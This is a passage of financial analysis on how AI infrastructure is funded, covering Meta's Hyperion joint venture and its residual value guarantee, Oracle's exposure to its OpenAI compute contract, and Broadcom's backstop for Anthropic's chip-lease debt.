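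Blue Owl's share of the development costs is $21.6 billion, nearly $6 billion less than Beignet borrowed. Interest probably explains much of the difference, since the bonds cost about $1.8 billion a year and Meta pays no rent until 2029.

S&P rated the bonds A-plus, one notch below Meta, and no other agency rated them. The bond manager PIMCO bought nearly $18 billion of them. They yielded 6.58 percent, which Fortune's *Meta's $27 billion bet turns AI compute into Wall Street's hottest new* (2025) described as closer to junk-bond yields.

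The only customer that signed the campus's power contract is Laidley, a former Meta subsidiary that now belongs to Beignet, according to Earthjustice's *Motion for Investigation of the New Financial Arrangement of Meta Platforms LLC*.

### The leases and the guarantee

Meta has leased the whole campus for four years from 2029, for about $12.3 billion in rent. It can renew the lease up to four times, for four years each time. If it renews every time, the lease will end in 2049, when the bonds mature.

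In 2033, 2037, 2041 and 2045, Meta can instead give up all or part of the campus. The property it leaves then goes up for sale. If the price is below an agreed minimum, Meta pays the difference under its residual value guarantee:

Meta's payment = the larger of zero and (guaranteed value − sale price)

Suppose Meta leaves in 2033, when the guaranteed value is $24 billion. Meta pays the $9 billion difference if the campus sells for $15 billion, and nothing if it sells for $26 billion. The guarantee works like a put option, which is the right to sell something at a fixed price even if it is worth less by then.

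Without the guarantee, lenders could count on only the first four years of rent, less than half of what Beignet borrowed. Clifford Chance, which advised on the Hyperion financing, explains in *The Data Center Lease is the Bond* (2026) that rating agencies give little or no value to renewals a tenant is free to refuse. The guaranteed value starts at about $28 billion, slightly more than the debt, and declines over time. Van Nieuwerburgh says the amounts are set so that the bonds can be repaid if Meta leaves. Bloomberg's *Meta’s Backstop Is Linchpin for $26 Billion AI Data-Center Deal* (2025) credits the guarantee with setting off a bidding war among lenders.

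The guarantee also makes Meta's option to leave less valuable. Meta is most likely to want to leave when demand for computing is weak, which is also when the campus would sell for the least and the guarantee would cost Meta the most.

Capacity's *Meta's $12bn El Paso bond exposes AI debt repricing* objects that bonds running to 2049 will far outlast the leases and the chips, which have a useful life of three to five years. The guarantee largely answers the objection about leases because it covers the first 16 years of operation, which include every date on which Meta can leave. The bonds don't finance the chips. The buildings could still become obsolete if new chips need different power or cooling, but Meta would then bear most of the loss, provided it could pay and the guarantee's conditions were met.

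### What Meta's balance sheet leaves out

The bonds don't appear on Meta's balance sheet because Meta doesn't consolidate the venture, meaning it doesn't add the venture's assets and debts to its own. Under US accounting rules, consolidation depends largely on who controls the decisions that matter most to the venture's results. Meta judged that these were decisions about finding new tenants or buyers for the campus, and that it didn't control them. Its auditor, EY, accepted this but listed it as a critical audit matter, the label for an especially difficult judgment, according to IFR's *Hyperion irony* (2026).

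The leases and the guarantee are Meta's obligations, but separate accounting rules keep them off its balance sheet at first. Meta records nothing for a lease until it begins in 2029, and then records only the first four years. It records a renewal in advance only if the renewal is likely enough, a threshold Van Nieuwerburgh puts at 70 percent. It records the guarantee only once a payment is probable.

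Suppose Meta has a 60 percent chance of renewing in 2033, a 20 percent chance of leaving and owing money under the guarantee, and a 20 percent chance of leaving and owing nothing. If renewing means $12 billion of rent and the guarantee would cost $9 billion, Meta's expected payment is (0.6 × $12 billion) + (0.2 × $9 billion) = $9 billion. Its balance sheet would show zero for these obligations because neither is likely enough to record.

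In *Data Centers*, the slides for a March talk, Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) called this a "probability vacuum" and said that one of the two obligations was certain to arise. That goes slightly too far, since Meta would owe neither if it left and the campus sold for more than the guaranteed value. But his broader point holds, because the accounts count two substantial risks as nothing.

Meta does disclose the promises, however, and its annual report puts its maximum exposure to the venture at $45.95 billion. IFR contrasts that figure with the decision not to consolidate the venture. Investors who read the notes to the accounts can make their own adjustment. According to Van Nieuwerburgh's slides, S&P made no adjustment for the later leases or the guarantee when it calculated Meta's debt.

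### What the arrangement costs Meta

Van Nieuwerburgh estimated that the bonds paid 1.2 percentage points more than Meta's own unsecured debt. On $27.3 billion, the difference is about $330 million in the first year and totals $5.7 billion by 2049, as Beignet gradually repays the bonds. In his draft, he put the total at "over $5 billion." Meta pays this extra cost through higher rent.

Much of the extra interest probably had causes other than credit risk. The price of the bonds rose from 100 to 110 soon after the sale, which lowered the yield to 5.68 percent. Assuming the yield on Meta's own debt didn't move, that closed three-quarters of the gap between the two yields, although nothing about the campus had changed. The bonds were new, complicated and harder to trade than ordinary corporate debt, and Beignet seems to have sold them too cheaply. PIMCO made a profit of about $2 billion.

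In Van Nieuwerburgh's view, Meta is paying to keep a balance sheet that looks like a software company's, and the high share price that goes with it. Meta was worth about $1.64 trillion in February 2026, so the deal pays for itself if it keeps the shares 0.35 percent higher than they would otherwise be. He didn't measure this effect, and it would be small if shareholders already count the leases as debt. IFR doubted that the deal was worth the trouble, since Meta could easily have borrowed the money itself.

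IFR also doubted that other companies could copy the deal, because another auditor might reject the same accounting. Meta (2026) used the structure again in July 2026, when it announced a venture with the investment firm BlackRock for a campus in El Paso, Texas. The venture has the same 80/20 ownership and four-year leases. The guaranteed value starts at about $13 billion, again slightly more than the debt, which is $12.5 billion.

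### Two tests of the debt

Summaries of Van Nieuwerburgh's podcast interview have conflated two measures of how much bad news the Hyperion debt can withstand, one concerning the campus's value and the other its income.

The test of value uses leverage, or debt as a share of assets. Beignet owes $27.3 billion against assets of $30.4 billion, which is 90 percent, compared with 25 percent for Meta at book value. The owners' equity is the remaining $3.1 billion, so a fall of about 10 percent in the assets' value would wipe it out. After a 20 percent fall, the assets would be worth $24.3 billion, and lenders who had to sell them would be $3 billion short without the guarantee. Leverage may be even higher than 90 percent, because the $30.4 billion looks like the total raised, including money for interest during construction, and a buyer wouldn't pay extra for interest Beignet had already paid.

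The income test uses the debt service coverage ratio, reported at about 1.15 for Hyperion. If Beignet repaid the bonds in equal yearly installments over the 20 years of leases, it would owe about $2.5 billion a year. At a ratio of 1.15, its yearly income would be about $2.9 billion, which gives it the 13 percent margin.

A project can fail one test and pass the other. If a glut of data centers cut Hyperion's value by 30 percent in 2030, the equity would be worth nothing on paper, but Meta would still owe the same rent and the bondholders would receive every payment. If a dispute let Meta withhold 15 percent of its rent, Beignet would fall short on its debt payments even if the campus hadn't lost any value. The loss of value would endanger lenders only when the lease ended or Meta defaulted, because repayment would then depend on the sale price and the guarantee.

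### The same campus with an unrated tenant

If an AI lab without an investment-grade rating signed the same leases and gave the same guarantee, the buildings, the rent and the legal structure would not change.

The bonds would lose their A-plus rating. Clifford Chance's lawyers write that the tenant's credit and the guarantee behind the rent limit the rating, however carefully the lease is drafted. In the deals they reviewed, bonds that relied on an unrated tenant alone were high-yield, or junk. The coverage ratio wouldn't preserve the rating either. KBRA calculated an average ratio of 1.14, almost the same as Hyperion's, for $14 billion of notes on a Michigan campus leased to Oracle. It rated the notes BBB, which is four notches below A-plus and the same as S&P's rating for Oracle.

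The guarantee would be worth much less coming from a lab, because the lab would be most likely to leave when it was short of money. Meta could abandon a campus it no longer needed and still pay the $9 billion from its advertising business. A lab that left because it was insolvent would owe the same $9 billion, but the lenders would have to claim it in bankruptcy court. If they recovered 30 percent, they would lose $6.3 billion, or about a quarter of a $24 billion debt.

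Anthropic's $249 billion in cash is far more than Hyperion's guaranteed value, but it doesn't solve this problem. Lenders couldn't call on the guarantee before 2033, and without revenue growth the cash would be gone by the end of 2030.

Lenders would also charge more. Epoch AI reported a rate of 8.5 percent on Anthropic's junior chip debt, which is a rough guide to what a lab would pay on a campus, although the rate is partly due to junior lenders being repaid after others. At 8.5 percent, yearly payments on $27.3 billion would rise from $2.5 billion to nearly $2.9 billion. The same rent would then give a coverage ratio of 0.99, so the project would miss payments even if the lab paid its rent in full.

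The owners would therefore have to borrow less. The table holds the rent and the $30.4 billion cost constant and shows how much debt the project could carry. The 1.40 ratio is an assumption about what cautious lenders might demand from a weaker tenant.

| Interest rate | Coverage ratio required | Maximum debt | Equity needed | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.58% (Hyperion) | 1.15 | $27.3 billion | $3.1 billion | 90% |
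| 8.5% | 1.15 | $23.6 billion | $6.8 billion | 78% |
| 8.5% | 1.40 | $19.4 billion | $11.0 billion | 64% |

Even with the same coverage ratio, the owners would have to put in more than twice as much of their own money. Actual loans show a similar difference. One CoreWeave loan advances 90 percent against one class of customer contract, reportedly Microsoft's, and 75 percent against another, reportedly OpenAI's, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *CoreWeave* (2026).

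A strong tenant doesn't always secure good financing terms, though. CleanSpark, a lower-rated company developing a data center for Meta, had to offer investors big concessions to raise money, according to The Information's *Meta Data Center Deal Tests Limits of AI Debt Markets*. At Hyperion, Meta also took on the risk of construction delays and cost overruns, so the bondholders didn't have to rely on a weaker developer to finish the campus.

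A hyperscaler's rent guarantee can offset much of the disadvantage of having an unrated tenant. Clifford Chance compares two campuses by the same developer, which sold bonds for them about six weeks apart. Beacon Point in Texas had an investment-grade hyperscaler as its tenant. At River Bend in Louisiana, a hyperscaler guaranteed an unrated tenant's rent, and the bonds still received an investment-grade rating of BBB-minus. Investors charged River Bend only about 0.2 percentage points more than Beacon Point, and differences in timing and construction terms may explain some of that gap.

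## OpenAI's contract with Oracle

Oracle leases data centers in its own name, fills them with chips and sells the computing power to OpenAI, which goes further than guaranteeing OpenAI's rent. Van Nieuwerburgh was referring to this arrangement when he wrote that the labs rent the hyperscalers' creditworthiness. Oracle is the least creditworthy of the five hyperscalers.

### What OpenAI agreed to buy

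In 2025, OpenAI agreed to buy $300 billion of computing power from Oracle over five years, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in World Finance's *Is computing power ABS on the horizon to fund AI?* The contract starts in 2027 and covers 4.5 gigawatts of capacity, according to pq-cybarg's *The AI Neocloud + Stargate Debt & Capacity-Commitment Circularity*. Spread evenly, the payments would be $60 billion a year, more than OpenAI's annualized revenue of about $50 billion.

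The payments may start lower. In June 2025, Oracle told investors that it had signed a cloud contract worth more than $30 billion a year from fiscal 2028, which begins in June 2027. Cape Fear Advisors' *Oracle, Adding It Up* points out that Oracle didn't name the customer. If it was OpenAI, five years at $30 billion would be only half of the reported total, so either the payments rise steeply or the companies enlarged the deal later.

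It isn't publicly known whether, or on what terms, OpenAI can end the contract early. PYMNTS's *The AI Boom's Second Act* suggested that the parties to such contracts might postpone, renegotiate or reassign them if usage lagged. The exit terms matter a great deal to Oracle's bondholders because, if OpenAI can leave at little cost, the $300 billion is closer to a sales forecast than to a debt.

Some bondholders are suing Oracle, claiming it hid its OpenAI risk. A Manhattan judge has refused to dismiss the case, and the next stage could force Oracle to reveal a figure it has never disclosed, according to Ehsan (2026), in *Oracle to Face Bondholders Who Say It Hid Its OpenAI Risk*. The ruling doesn't decide whether the bondholders are right.

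The contract appears to have stayed close to its original size through 2026. In November, *AI Patient Zero* (Dubitsky 2026) attributed about 45 percent of Oracle's $664 billion backlog, or $299 billion, to OpenAI. Some of the capacity Oracle is preparing for OpenAI is unfinished. Unnamed sources told Zitron, a harsh critic of the AI companies, that at most four of eight buildings at a campus in Abilene, Texas, were working in September (*Concentration Risk*, 2026).

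### Who still owes money if OpenAI stops paying

Jupiter, a campus in New Mexico, has an $18 billion loan that Dubitsky calls Oracle's, but in this kind of financing the developer borrows the money and Oracle pays rent. If the loan charges 7 percent and is repaid in equal installments over 20 years, the developer owes $1.70 billion a year. With the same coverage ratio as Hyperion, about 1.15, Oracle's rent would be $1.95 billion a year. The interest rate, repayment schedule and coverage ratio are illustrative assumptions.

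If OpenAI stops paying Oracle, Oracle still owes the developer $1.95 billion a year. It also owes its chip suppliers and any lenders who financed the chips. In its annual report, Oracle (2026) warned that if a key customer can't pay, it could be locked into years of commitments for excess space, equipment and financing without the matching revenue.

If Oracle then stops paying rent, the developer loses its income but still owes the lenders $1.70 billion a year. The lenders can take the campus and pursue the developer's claim against Oracle. That claim may be small compared with the loan, because US bankruptcy law lets a bankrupt tenant abandon a lease and limits the landlord's claim for future rent to at most three years' worth. For Jupiter, that would be about $5.9 billion. If the developer fails as well, nobody else owes the lenders anything unless they negotiated a further guarantee, and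 their recovery depends mostly on what the campus sells for.

OpenAI's default alone would therefore cost Jupiter's lenders nothing as long as Oracle kept paying. One such rent bill would take about 6 percent of Oracle's operating cash flow, which was $32.0 billion in the fiscal year that ended in May 2026. But Oracle's data center leases that haven't yet begun total $288 billion, according to 中财网's *Oracle AI烧钱债务危机警报 CDS飙至历史高位* (2026). Spread over 15 years, they would cost about $19 billion a year, or 60 percent of that cash flow.

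The Jupiter loan recently traded at about 90 cents on the dollar. The loan has five years left and pays 7 percent interest, so a buyer at that price would earn about 9.6 percent a year if the borrower paid in full. Investors demanded that extra return even though Oracle still had an investment-grade rating.

### Why the risk moves to Oracle

Building 4.5 gigawatts of capacity would cost about $185 billion, based on Van Nieuwerburgh's estimates. Roughly $59 billion of that is for buildings and power equipment, which developers and their lenders can finance. The other $126 billion is for chips and other computing equipment, which Oracle has to pay for in addition to rent unless its customer does. Oracle therefore bears the risk on the larger part of the investment, which also loses value faster.

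Oracle told investors that its data center leases typically don't match its customer contracts in duration or pricing. If OpenAI paid in full for five years and then left, Oracle would still owe ten years of rent on a 15-year lease.

A simple example shows how much protection Oracle gives the developers' lenders. Assume that OpenAI has a 5 percent chance of defaulting in a given year. Oracle has a 0.5 percent chance of defaulting if OpenAI keeps paying, and a 30 percent chance if it doesn't. Oracle's total chance of default is then:

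(0.95 × 0.005) + (0.05 × 0.30) = 0.020, or 2 percent

The lenders are better off relying on Oracle than on OpenAI, because their chance of losing the tenant's payments falls from 5 percent to 2 percent. But three-quarters of the remaining risk comes from OpenAI. Oracle's ordinary bondholders, some of whom lent to it when it was a database company with no OpenAI contract, are worse off because the chance that Oracle defaults has risen from 0.5 percent to 2 percent.

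In his September draft, Van Nieuwerburgh wrote that such arrangements "transform rather than eliminate risk." Because Oracle is the intermediary, its shareholders would take the first losses from an OpenAI default. Oracle's bondholders and the developers' lenders would lose money only if those losses were too large for Oracle to survive.

### Oracle's debt and credit ratings

中财网 put Oracle's debt at $125.3 billion, while Dubitsky put it at $135 billion. Oracle's free cash flow was minus $23.7 billion in fiscal 2026 and about minus $5 billion in the quarter from June to August 2026.

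That quarter looks better than the year is likely to be. Oracle's operating cash flow reached $23 billion, partly because customers paid in advance, according to AlphaSense's *Oracle Corp Earnings*. Quirke (2026) reported in *Oracle Is One Step From Junk* that S&P expects a deficit of about $42 billion for fiscal 2027 as a whole. Oracle's management doesn't expect positive free cash flow until the second half of fiscal 2028, which starts in December 2027. By then OpenAI should have begun paying under the large contract, so Oracle's recovery depends on those payments.

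S&P cut Oracle's rating from BBB to BBB-minus, the lowest investment-grade rating, on 9 July. According to Bolsamania's *S&P deja a Oracle a un solo escalón del bono basura* (2026), S&P kept a stable outlook, which means it didn't expect to change the rating again soon. S&P had raised its forecast of Oracle's capital spending in 2027 from $60 billion to $95 billion. 董 reported in *标普下调甲骨文债券评级，点名OpenAI为“信用风险”* that S&P also called OpenAI a key credit risk. Moody's rating was still one step higher in July, at Baa2, but with a negative outlook.

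Koharki (2026) argued in September, in *S&P kept Oracle investment grade. Its own numbers don't support that call*, that the rating is still too high. Dubitsky calculated that Oracle's debt is 9.3 times its earnings, compared with the roughly 3 times he considers suitable for an investment-grade company, and concluded that the rating is six steps too high. Ratios like this look especially bad if they include leases on unopened buildings, which don't bring in revenue yet. They are more useful for judging what would happen if OpenAI never paid.

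A downgrade of Oracle to junk would affect many investors. Oracle has about $117 billion of bonds in Bloomberg's US investment-grade index, more than any other company outside finance, according to 赵 in *AI风向标！甲骨文债券CDS升至历史新高*. The index uses the middle of the ratings from S&P, Moody's and Fitch, so another cut by S&P alone wouldn't necessarily remove Oracle. In July, the Morgan Stanley analyst Lindsay Tyler advised investors to watch Moody's for this or a similar reason, and wrote that a fall to junk wasn't imminent.

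### The cost of insuring Oracle's debt

Prices for credit default swaps on Oracle's debt have risen much more than would be expected from the change in its ratings. Traders quote these prices in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point), so insuring $10 million of debt at 40 basis points costs $40,000 a year.

The price of insuring Oracle's debt rose from about 40 basis points at the start of 2025 to a record 198 by April 2026, according to Bahure (2026), in *Who is paying for AI?* 赵 dates that record to 27 March. The price has since nearly doubled, reaching a record 384.87 basis points on 4 December, up 21 in a day, according to *Oracle debt insurance hits record high as shares slide*, BriefTea's summary of a Reuters story.

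The table converts these prices into default probabilities in the same way as for CoreWeave, assuming that lenders recover 40 percent.

| Date | Yearly cost of insurance (basis points) | Implied chance of default within five years |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 40 | 3% |
| November 2025 | 151 | 12% |
| 27 March 2026 | 198 | 15% |
| 20 July 2026 | 203 | 16% |
| 12 November 2026 | about 300 | 22% |
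| 4 December 2026 | 385 | 27% |

As with CoreWeave, these percentages overstate the true chance of default, because supply and demand also affect the price of insurance. BIS attributed the earlier rise in hyperscalers' insurance costs partly to the amount of debt they were selling and partly to doubts about whether their projects would pay off. *The cost of insuring against AI company defaults spikes* (DiMauro, 2026) reported that by October 2026 investors were buying protection against defaults by heavily indebted AI builders, including Oracle. Some of them may have bought protection on Oracle's debt as an imperfect but convenient substitute for protection against OpenAI's failure.

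The swaps cover Oracle's own debt, so they don't pay out if OpenAI misses a payment and Oracle covers it, and they don't directly measure how much Jupiter's lenders would lose. Still, their latest move is good evidence that investors see OpenAI's risk as Oracle's, because it followed a report that OpenAI's annualized revenue was almost 20 percent below its internal target. 信報財經新聞's *AI丨甲骨文信用風險指標升至新高 股價瀉逾9%* linked the two, explaining that any slowdown at OpenAI raises doubts about its promises to Oracle.

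Bond yields have risen too. Oracle's bonds due in 2036 yielded 8.91 percent on the same day, slightly more than the 8.5 percent that junior lenders earned in an earlier financing of Anthropic's chips. The dates and terms differ, so the comparison doesn't prove that Oracle is the riskier borrower. But OpenAI gains less from relying on Oracle's credit when investors charge Oracle roughly what they have charged an AI lab.

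### How much of each hyperscaler's backlog comes from the labs

Oracle's backlog is the contracted revenue it hasn't yet earned. In July, S&P estimated that OpenAI accounted for about half of the $638 billion total. Dubitsky later put OpenAI's share at 45 percent of the larger September total, so the two estimates are close in dollars, at about $319 billion and $299 billion.

Oracle has recorded little of this money as revenue so far. No customer supplied 10 percent or more of Oracle's revenue in fiscal 2026, according to Medici List's *ORACLE CORP*, a summary of the annual report, so OpenAI accounted for less than $6.7 billion. Tunguz, an investor, projected that OpenAI's share of Oracle's revenue could reach 33 percent by 2028. Oracle's dependence on OpenAI will grow quickly as the campuses open, and an OpenAI default would cost Oracle far more after it has bought the chips than before.

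Microsoft has a similar concentration. In January 2026, it said OpenAI made up about 45 percent, or roughly $281 billion, of its $625 billion commercial backlog. Comparable percentages for Amazon and Google are harder to find. Anthropic's contracts give minimum dollar amounts, not shares of a backlog.

| Company | S&P rating (July 2026) | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | BBB-minus | About $300 billion; 45–50% of backlog | No figure published |
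| Microsoft | AAA | About $281 billion; 45% of backlog (end of 2025) | At least $44.9 billion |
| Amazon | AA | At least $38 billion; share not published | At least $110.0 billion; share not published |
| Google (Alphabet) | AA+ | No figure published | At least $121.3 billion; share not published |

OpenAI has promised Microsoft and Oracle about the same amount, but a default would hurt Oracle much more. OpenAI's $299 billion commitment to Oracle is about four and a half times Oracle's revenue in fiscal 2026, while its $281 billion commitment to Microsoft is roughly one year of Microsoft's revenue or less. Microsoft can also pay for idle data centers with profits from its other businesses, but Oracle already spends more than its operations bring in.

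Microsoft, Amazon and Google could also use much of the spare capacity themselves, while Oracle has fewer uses of its own for the chips and would depend more on finding outside customers. S&P made this comparison when it downgraded Oracle, noting that the other three companies have large internal workloads and stronger finances. According to 董, S&P added that OpenAI's collapse would still hit those three companies' balance sheets hard.

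### Oracle's reply

Oracle says it needs to raise less money than the size of its contracts suggests, because some customers pay for the chips in advance or supply their own. In June, Oracle (2026) put the value of this hardware at $75 billion. Such contracts reduce how much Oracle has to borrow and how much it would lose if the customer failed.

The protection Oracle gets from prepaid or customer-supplied chips probably covers little of OpenAI's $300 billion contract. Oracle said that such chips accounted for most of the backlog it added between December 2025 and May 2026, but it had signed the OpenAI contract earlier, and its backlog was already $523 billion by the end of November 2025.

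Oracle plans to raise about $40 billion in fiscal 2027, after raising $43 billion of debt and $5 billion of equity the year before. By September, it had sold $20 billion of shares. Oracle (2026) also said more than $30 billion of newly signed AI contracts wouldn't require it to raise more money. The planned amount is about the same as the deficit S&P expects, so it looks adequate if customers pay on time.

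In June, Oracle said it didn't expect to sell more debt in 2026. If it sells no more debt or shares before January, it will have to raise the remaining $20 billion or so between January and May 2027. Borrowing it all at 8.9 percent, instead of 5.7 percent, the rate at which it issued its 2036 bonds, would cost about $640 million more a year, which Oracle could afford. The greater danger is that OpenAI misses payments while Oracle still needs to borrow, because lenders might then refuse to lend at any reasonable rate.

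As for finding other customers, Oracle said in September that customers were using 97.9 percent of its AI chips. It had renewed or resold capacity at prices 20 percent higher than in earlier contracts, according to AlphaSense. Oracle has more than 700 AI customers and says it can move capacity between them within hours, according to Rallies' *Oracle's $300B OpenAI Deal and $523B RPO Expose Future AI Oversupply Risk*.

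These figures are good evidence that Oracle could replace a small customer in the current market, but replacing OpenAI would be much harder. Oracle delivered 850 megawatts between June and early September, which was 73 percent of what it delivered in the whole previous fiscal year. That implies about 1,160 megawatts for that year, and OpenAI's 4.5 gigawatts is nearly four times that total. If OpenAI failed because demand for AI had weakened, Oracle would have to find buyers for all of that capacity while other providers were also trying to fill empty data centers.

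## Anthropic's chip lease and Broadcom's backstop

In June 2026, Broadcom supported a loan for chips that Anthropic leases. Broadcom owes the lenders money only if Anthropic defaults and the chips are worth less than the debt Broadcom supports. This obligation is more limited than that of Oracle, which owes rent on its data centers whether or not OpenAI pays. The deal is unusually informative about Anthropic's credit because some investors lent with Broadcom's support and others without it, against the same chips and lease.

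### How the lease and the loans work

The chips are tensor processing units (TPUs), which Google develops with Broadcom for AI. They come in racks, cabinets of chips and networking equipment. An SPV borrows money to buy the racks and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's rent covers the interest and principal, and the lenders can have the racks sold if Anthropic stops paying. The racks will provide more than 1 gigawatt of capacity in data centers that Fluidstack, a neocloud, rents for Anthropic. Separate loans, supported by Google, finance the data centers.

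Broadcom (2026) announced the deal on 9 June as the first on AI XPV, a financing platform meant to supply labs including Anthropic and OpenAI with more than 20 gigawatts through 2028. The investment firm Apollo led the lenders, alongside Blackstone and several banks. Broadcom rounds the debt to $35 billion, while Epoch AI puts it at $34.5 billion. An Apollo unit set up the SPV, and other investors took about half of the debt, according to Quartz (2026).

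Apollo also put in the SPV's equity, about $800 million, according to *Anthropic, the financing before the filing*, in which Cape Fear Advisors pieced the deal together from several companies' filings and press reports. Debt therefore pays for about 98 percent of the SPV's $35.3 billion, compared with 90 percent at Hyperion. With so little equity, almost any loss on the racks would reach the lenders or Broadcom.

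The lenders release the money as the racks arrive, in about 16 stages of roughly $2.2 billion each. Epoch AI expects the SPV to have received about $24 billion by summer 2027. Latham (2026), the law firm that advised Apollo, describes a schedule lasting several years, so the other $10.5 billion may come later. Releasing the money in stages keeps the debt roughly in line with the value of the equipment securing it. If Anthropic defaulted when the SPV had drawn $10 billion, the lenders would have about $10 billion of equipment as collateral.

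The debt has three tranches, which are slices with their own interest rates and their own places in the order of repayment.

| Tranche | Amount | Interest rate | Repaid | Broadcom's support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 point above Treasuries | Before B | Yes |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Before B | Yes |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | After A1 and A2 | No |

The A1 and A2 tranches are senior debt, and B is junior. Banks bought the A1 notes. Both senior tranches received private mid-investment-grade ratings, according to Communications Today.

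### Who gets paid after a default

Suppose Anthropic stops paying just after the last racks arrive, when all $34.5 billion is outstanding. If the racks sell for $15 billion, the senior lenders receive all of it, Broadcom pays them the remaining $15 billion they are owed, and the junior lenders lose their entire $4.5 billion. If the racks sell for $32 billion, the senior lenders receive their full $30 billion, Broadcom pays nothing, and the junior lenders recover $2 billion.

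Leaving aside unpaid interest and the costs of a sale, the rules are:

Broadcom's payment = the larger of zero and ($30 billion − sale price), up to $29 billion

Junior lenders' recovery = the larger of zero and (sale price − $30 billion), up to $4.5 billion

| Racks sell for | Senior lenders receive from the sale | Broadcom pays | Junior lenders receive | Left for the SPV's owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
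| $0 | $0 | $29 billion | $0 | $0 |
| $15 billion | $15 billion | $15 billion | $0 | $0 |
| $25 billion | $25 billion | $5 billion | $0 | $0 |
| $32 billion | $30 billion | $0 | $2 billion | $0 |
| $36 billion | $30 billion | $0 | $4.5 billion | $1.5 billion |

The junior lenders get nothing back unless the racks sell for more than 85 percent of what the SPV raised to buy them. Used computer equipment rarely holds its value that well, so the junior lenders would probably lose most or all of their money if Anthropic defaulted early.

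The $29 billion limit comes from the quarterly report that Broadcom (2026) filed in June. It is $1 billion less than the senior debt, although Quartz describes Broadcom as covering the senior lenders' whole balance. The gap would cost the lenders money only if the racks sold for less than $1 billion. It may never matter, because Broadcom's exposure rises as racks arrive and falls as Anthropic pays. If Anthropic's early rent repays $1 billion of senior debt before the last racks arrive, the senior debt outstanding will never exceed $29 billion.

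Broadcom can also take over Anthropic's lease instead of having the racks sold. If Treasuries yield 4 percent, the SPV's debt has an average interest rate of about 6 percent, and the SPV needs roughly $8.2 billion of rent a year to repay it in five equal yearly installments. If Broadcom took over the lease and found a customer willing to pay 60 percent of that rent, it would lose about $3.3 billion a year. Over five years it would lose about $16 billion, which is close to what it would pay if the racks sold for $15 billion, but the payments would be spread over those years. The junior lenders would also benefit if Broadcom paid the full rent, so their notes may depend slightly on Broadcom even though it doesn't guarantee them.

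### What the interest rates reveal

The junior notes pay 2.75 percentage points more than the A2 notes, a difference of $660 million a year on $24 billion of debt. Epoch AI points out that this difference reflects two protections, since the A2 lenders have Broadcom's support and also get paid first. Broadcom's support is therefore worth at most 2.75 points to them.

For example, if senior lenders would have charged 7 percent without Broadcom's support, then the support was worth 1.25 points, or $300 million a year, and being repaid first was worth the other 1.5 points. Nobody offered senior debt without the support, so the actual split is unknown.

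The upper bound also assumes that Anthropic could have found enough lenders without Broadcom. Selling $4.5 billion of unsupported notes at 8.5 percent doesn't prove that investors would have bought $34.5 billion at that rate. Many would have needed the notes to be rated investment grade, and the rest might have demanded far more interest to lend that much. Broadcom's support may have affected how much the SPV could borrow more than the rate it paid.

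The method used for CoreWeave's swaps turns the gap into a default probability. If junior lenders would lose 60 percent of what they are owed in a default, and the A2 notes carry no risk, the probability is 2.75 ÷ 0.60, or about 4.6 percent a year. Over the five-year lease, that compounds to about 21 percent.

Like CoreWeave's swap price, this is not a forecast, because part of the extra interest pays investors for bearing risk and for holding debt that is hard to sell. The 60 percent is also a guess. If junior lenders lost everything, as they do in most rows of the table above, the same gap would imply a default probability of only 2.75 percent a year.

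The price also moved for reasons that had little to do with Anthropic's finances. On 2 June, days before the deal closed, Semafor reported that the supported debt would pay 4.75 to 5 percent and that lenders were discussing 8.75 to 9 percent for the rest. That gap of about 4 points would imply a default probability of 6.7 percent a year on the same assumptions. The implied probability had fallen by about a third by closing, after the lenders and the SPV continued negotiating and split the supported debt into two tranches with different rates.

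Semafor's source said 4.75 to 5 percent was close to Broadcom's own borrowing costs. The A2 notes paid 5.75 percent, which by that estimate is about 0.75 to 1 percentage point more than Broadcom would pay to borrow directly. Hyperion's debt paid 1.2 points more than Meta's own, which suggests that borrowing through a guaranteed SPV costs extra even when the guarantor is strong.

### Could Anthropic have borrowed the money alone?

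In March, Van Nieuwerburgh judged that the labs couldn't support large infrastructure financings on their own. The junior notes are evidence against a strict reading of that judgment, since they were a large loan, at $4.5 billion, and the lenders relied on Anthropic's rent and the resale value of the racks. The lenders also accepted a lower rate than had been discussed days earlier, so the notes were evidently not hard to sell. But Broadcom supported the other 87 percent of the debt, and Semafor concluded that Anthropic still needs another company's backing.

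Epoch AI is more optimistic, concluding that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of frontier computing. Anthropic announced its $50 billion infrastructure program in November 2025, when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion. Its partners have since raised nearly $50 billion of debt for chips and buildings. Epoch AI calls this a good test of whether investors will lend against future growth, because much of the financing was arranged before Anthropic's revenue jumped.

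The test is weaker than that suggests. The chip loan makes up more than two-thirds of the debt, and its lenders may have begun negotiating when Anthropic was much smaller, but they didn't agree on a price until June. By then, Anthropic's annualized revenue had passed $47 billion and it had just raised $65 billion from investors.

Epoch AI also predicted that a record of payments would attract more lenders and make later deals larger and cheaper. The next deal was larger. Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley (2026) announced on 26 October that they would provide $63 billion for another set of Broadcom's chips, which a new SPV will lease to Anthropic, with deliveries starting in 2027. Dina (2026) had reported talks with Apollo and Blackstone in August, in *Broadcom seeks $60bn of debt for Anthropic's chips*. By October the three banks had joined, and Apollo was not among the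 lead lenders.

Broadcom's support in the October deal covers only an amount equal to the first-lien debt, which has the first claim on the collateral. That debt is about $43.5 billion, according to two people quoted in *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion to finance Broadcom AI*, a Reuters report published by KSL. Broadcom doesn't support the remaining $19.5 billion. Most of that portion is probably the $18 billion of junior chip debt that KBRA and Morningstar DBRS rated double-B.

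| | June 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total debt | $34.5 billion | $63 billion |
| With Broadcom's support | $30 billion | About $43.5 billion |
| Without it | $4.5 billion | About $19.5 billion |
| Share without it | 13% | 31% |

The October deal is better evidence for Epoch AI's view than the June deal. In under five months, debt without Broadcom's support more than quadrupled in amount and more than doubled as a share of the total. But Blackstone alone provides the committed part of the October junior debt, so the deal shows one large lender's confidence more than the broad market's. Broadcom also supports about three-quarters of the $97.5 billion borrowed across the two deals.

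Epoch AI's view is still compatible with Van Nieuwerburgh's. But if most lenders lend because of Broadcom's promise, the buildout can continue only as long as Broadcom can keep making such promises.

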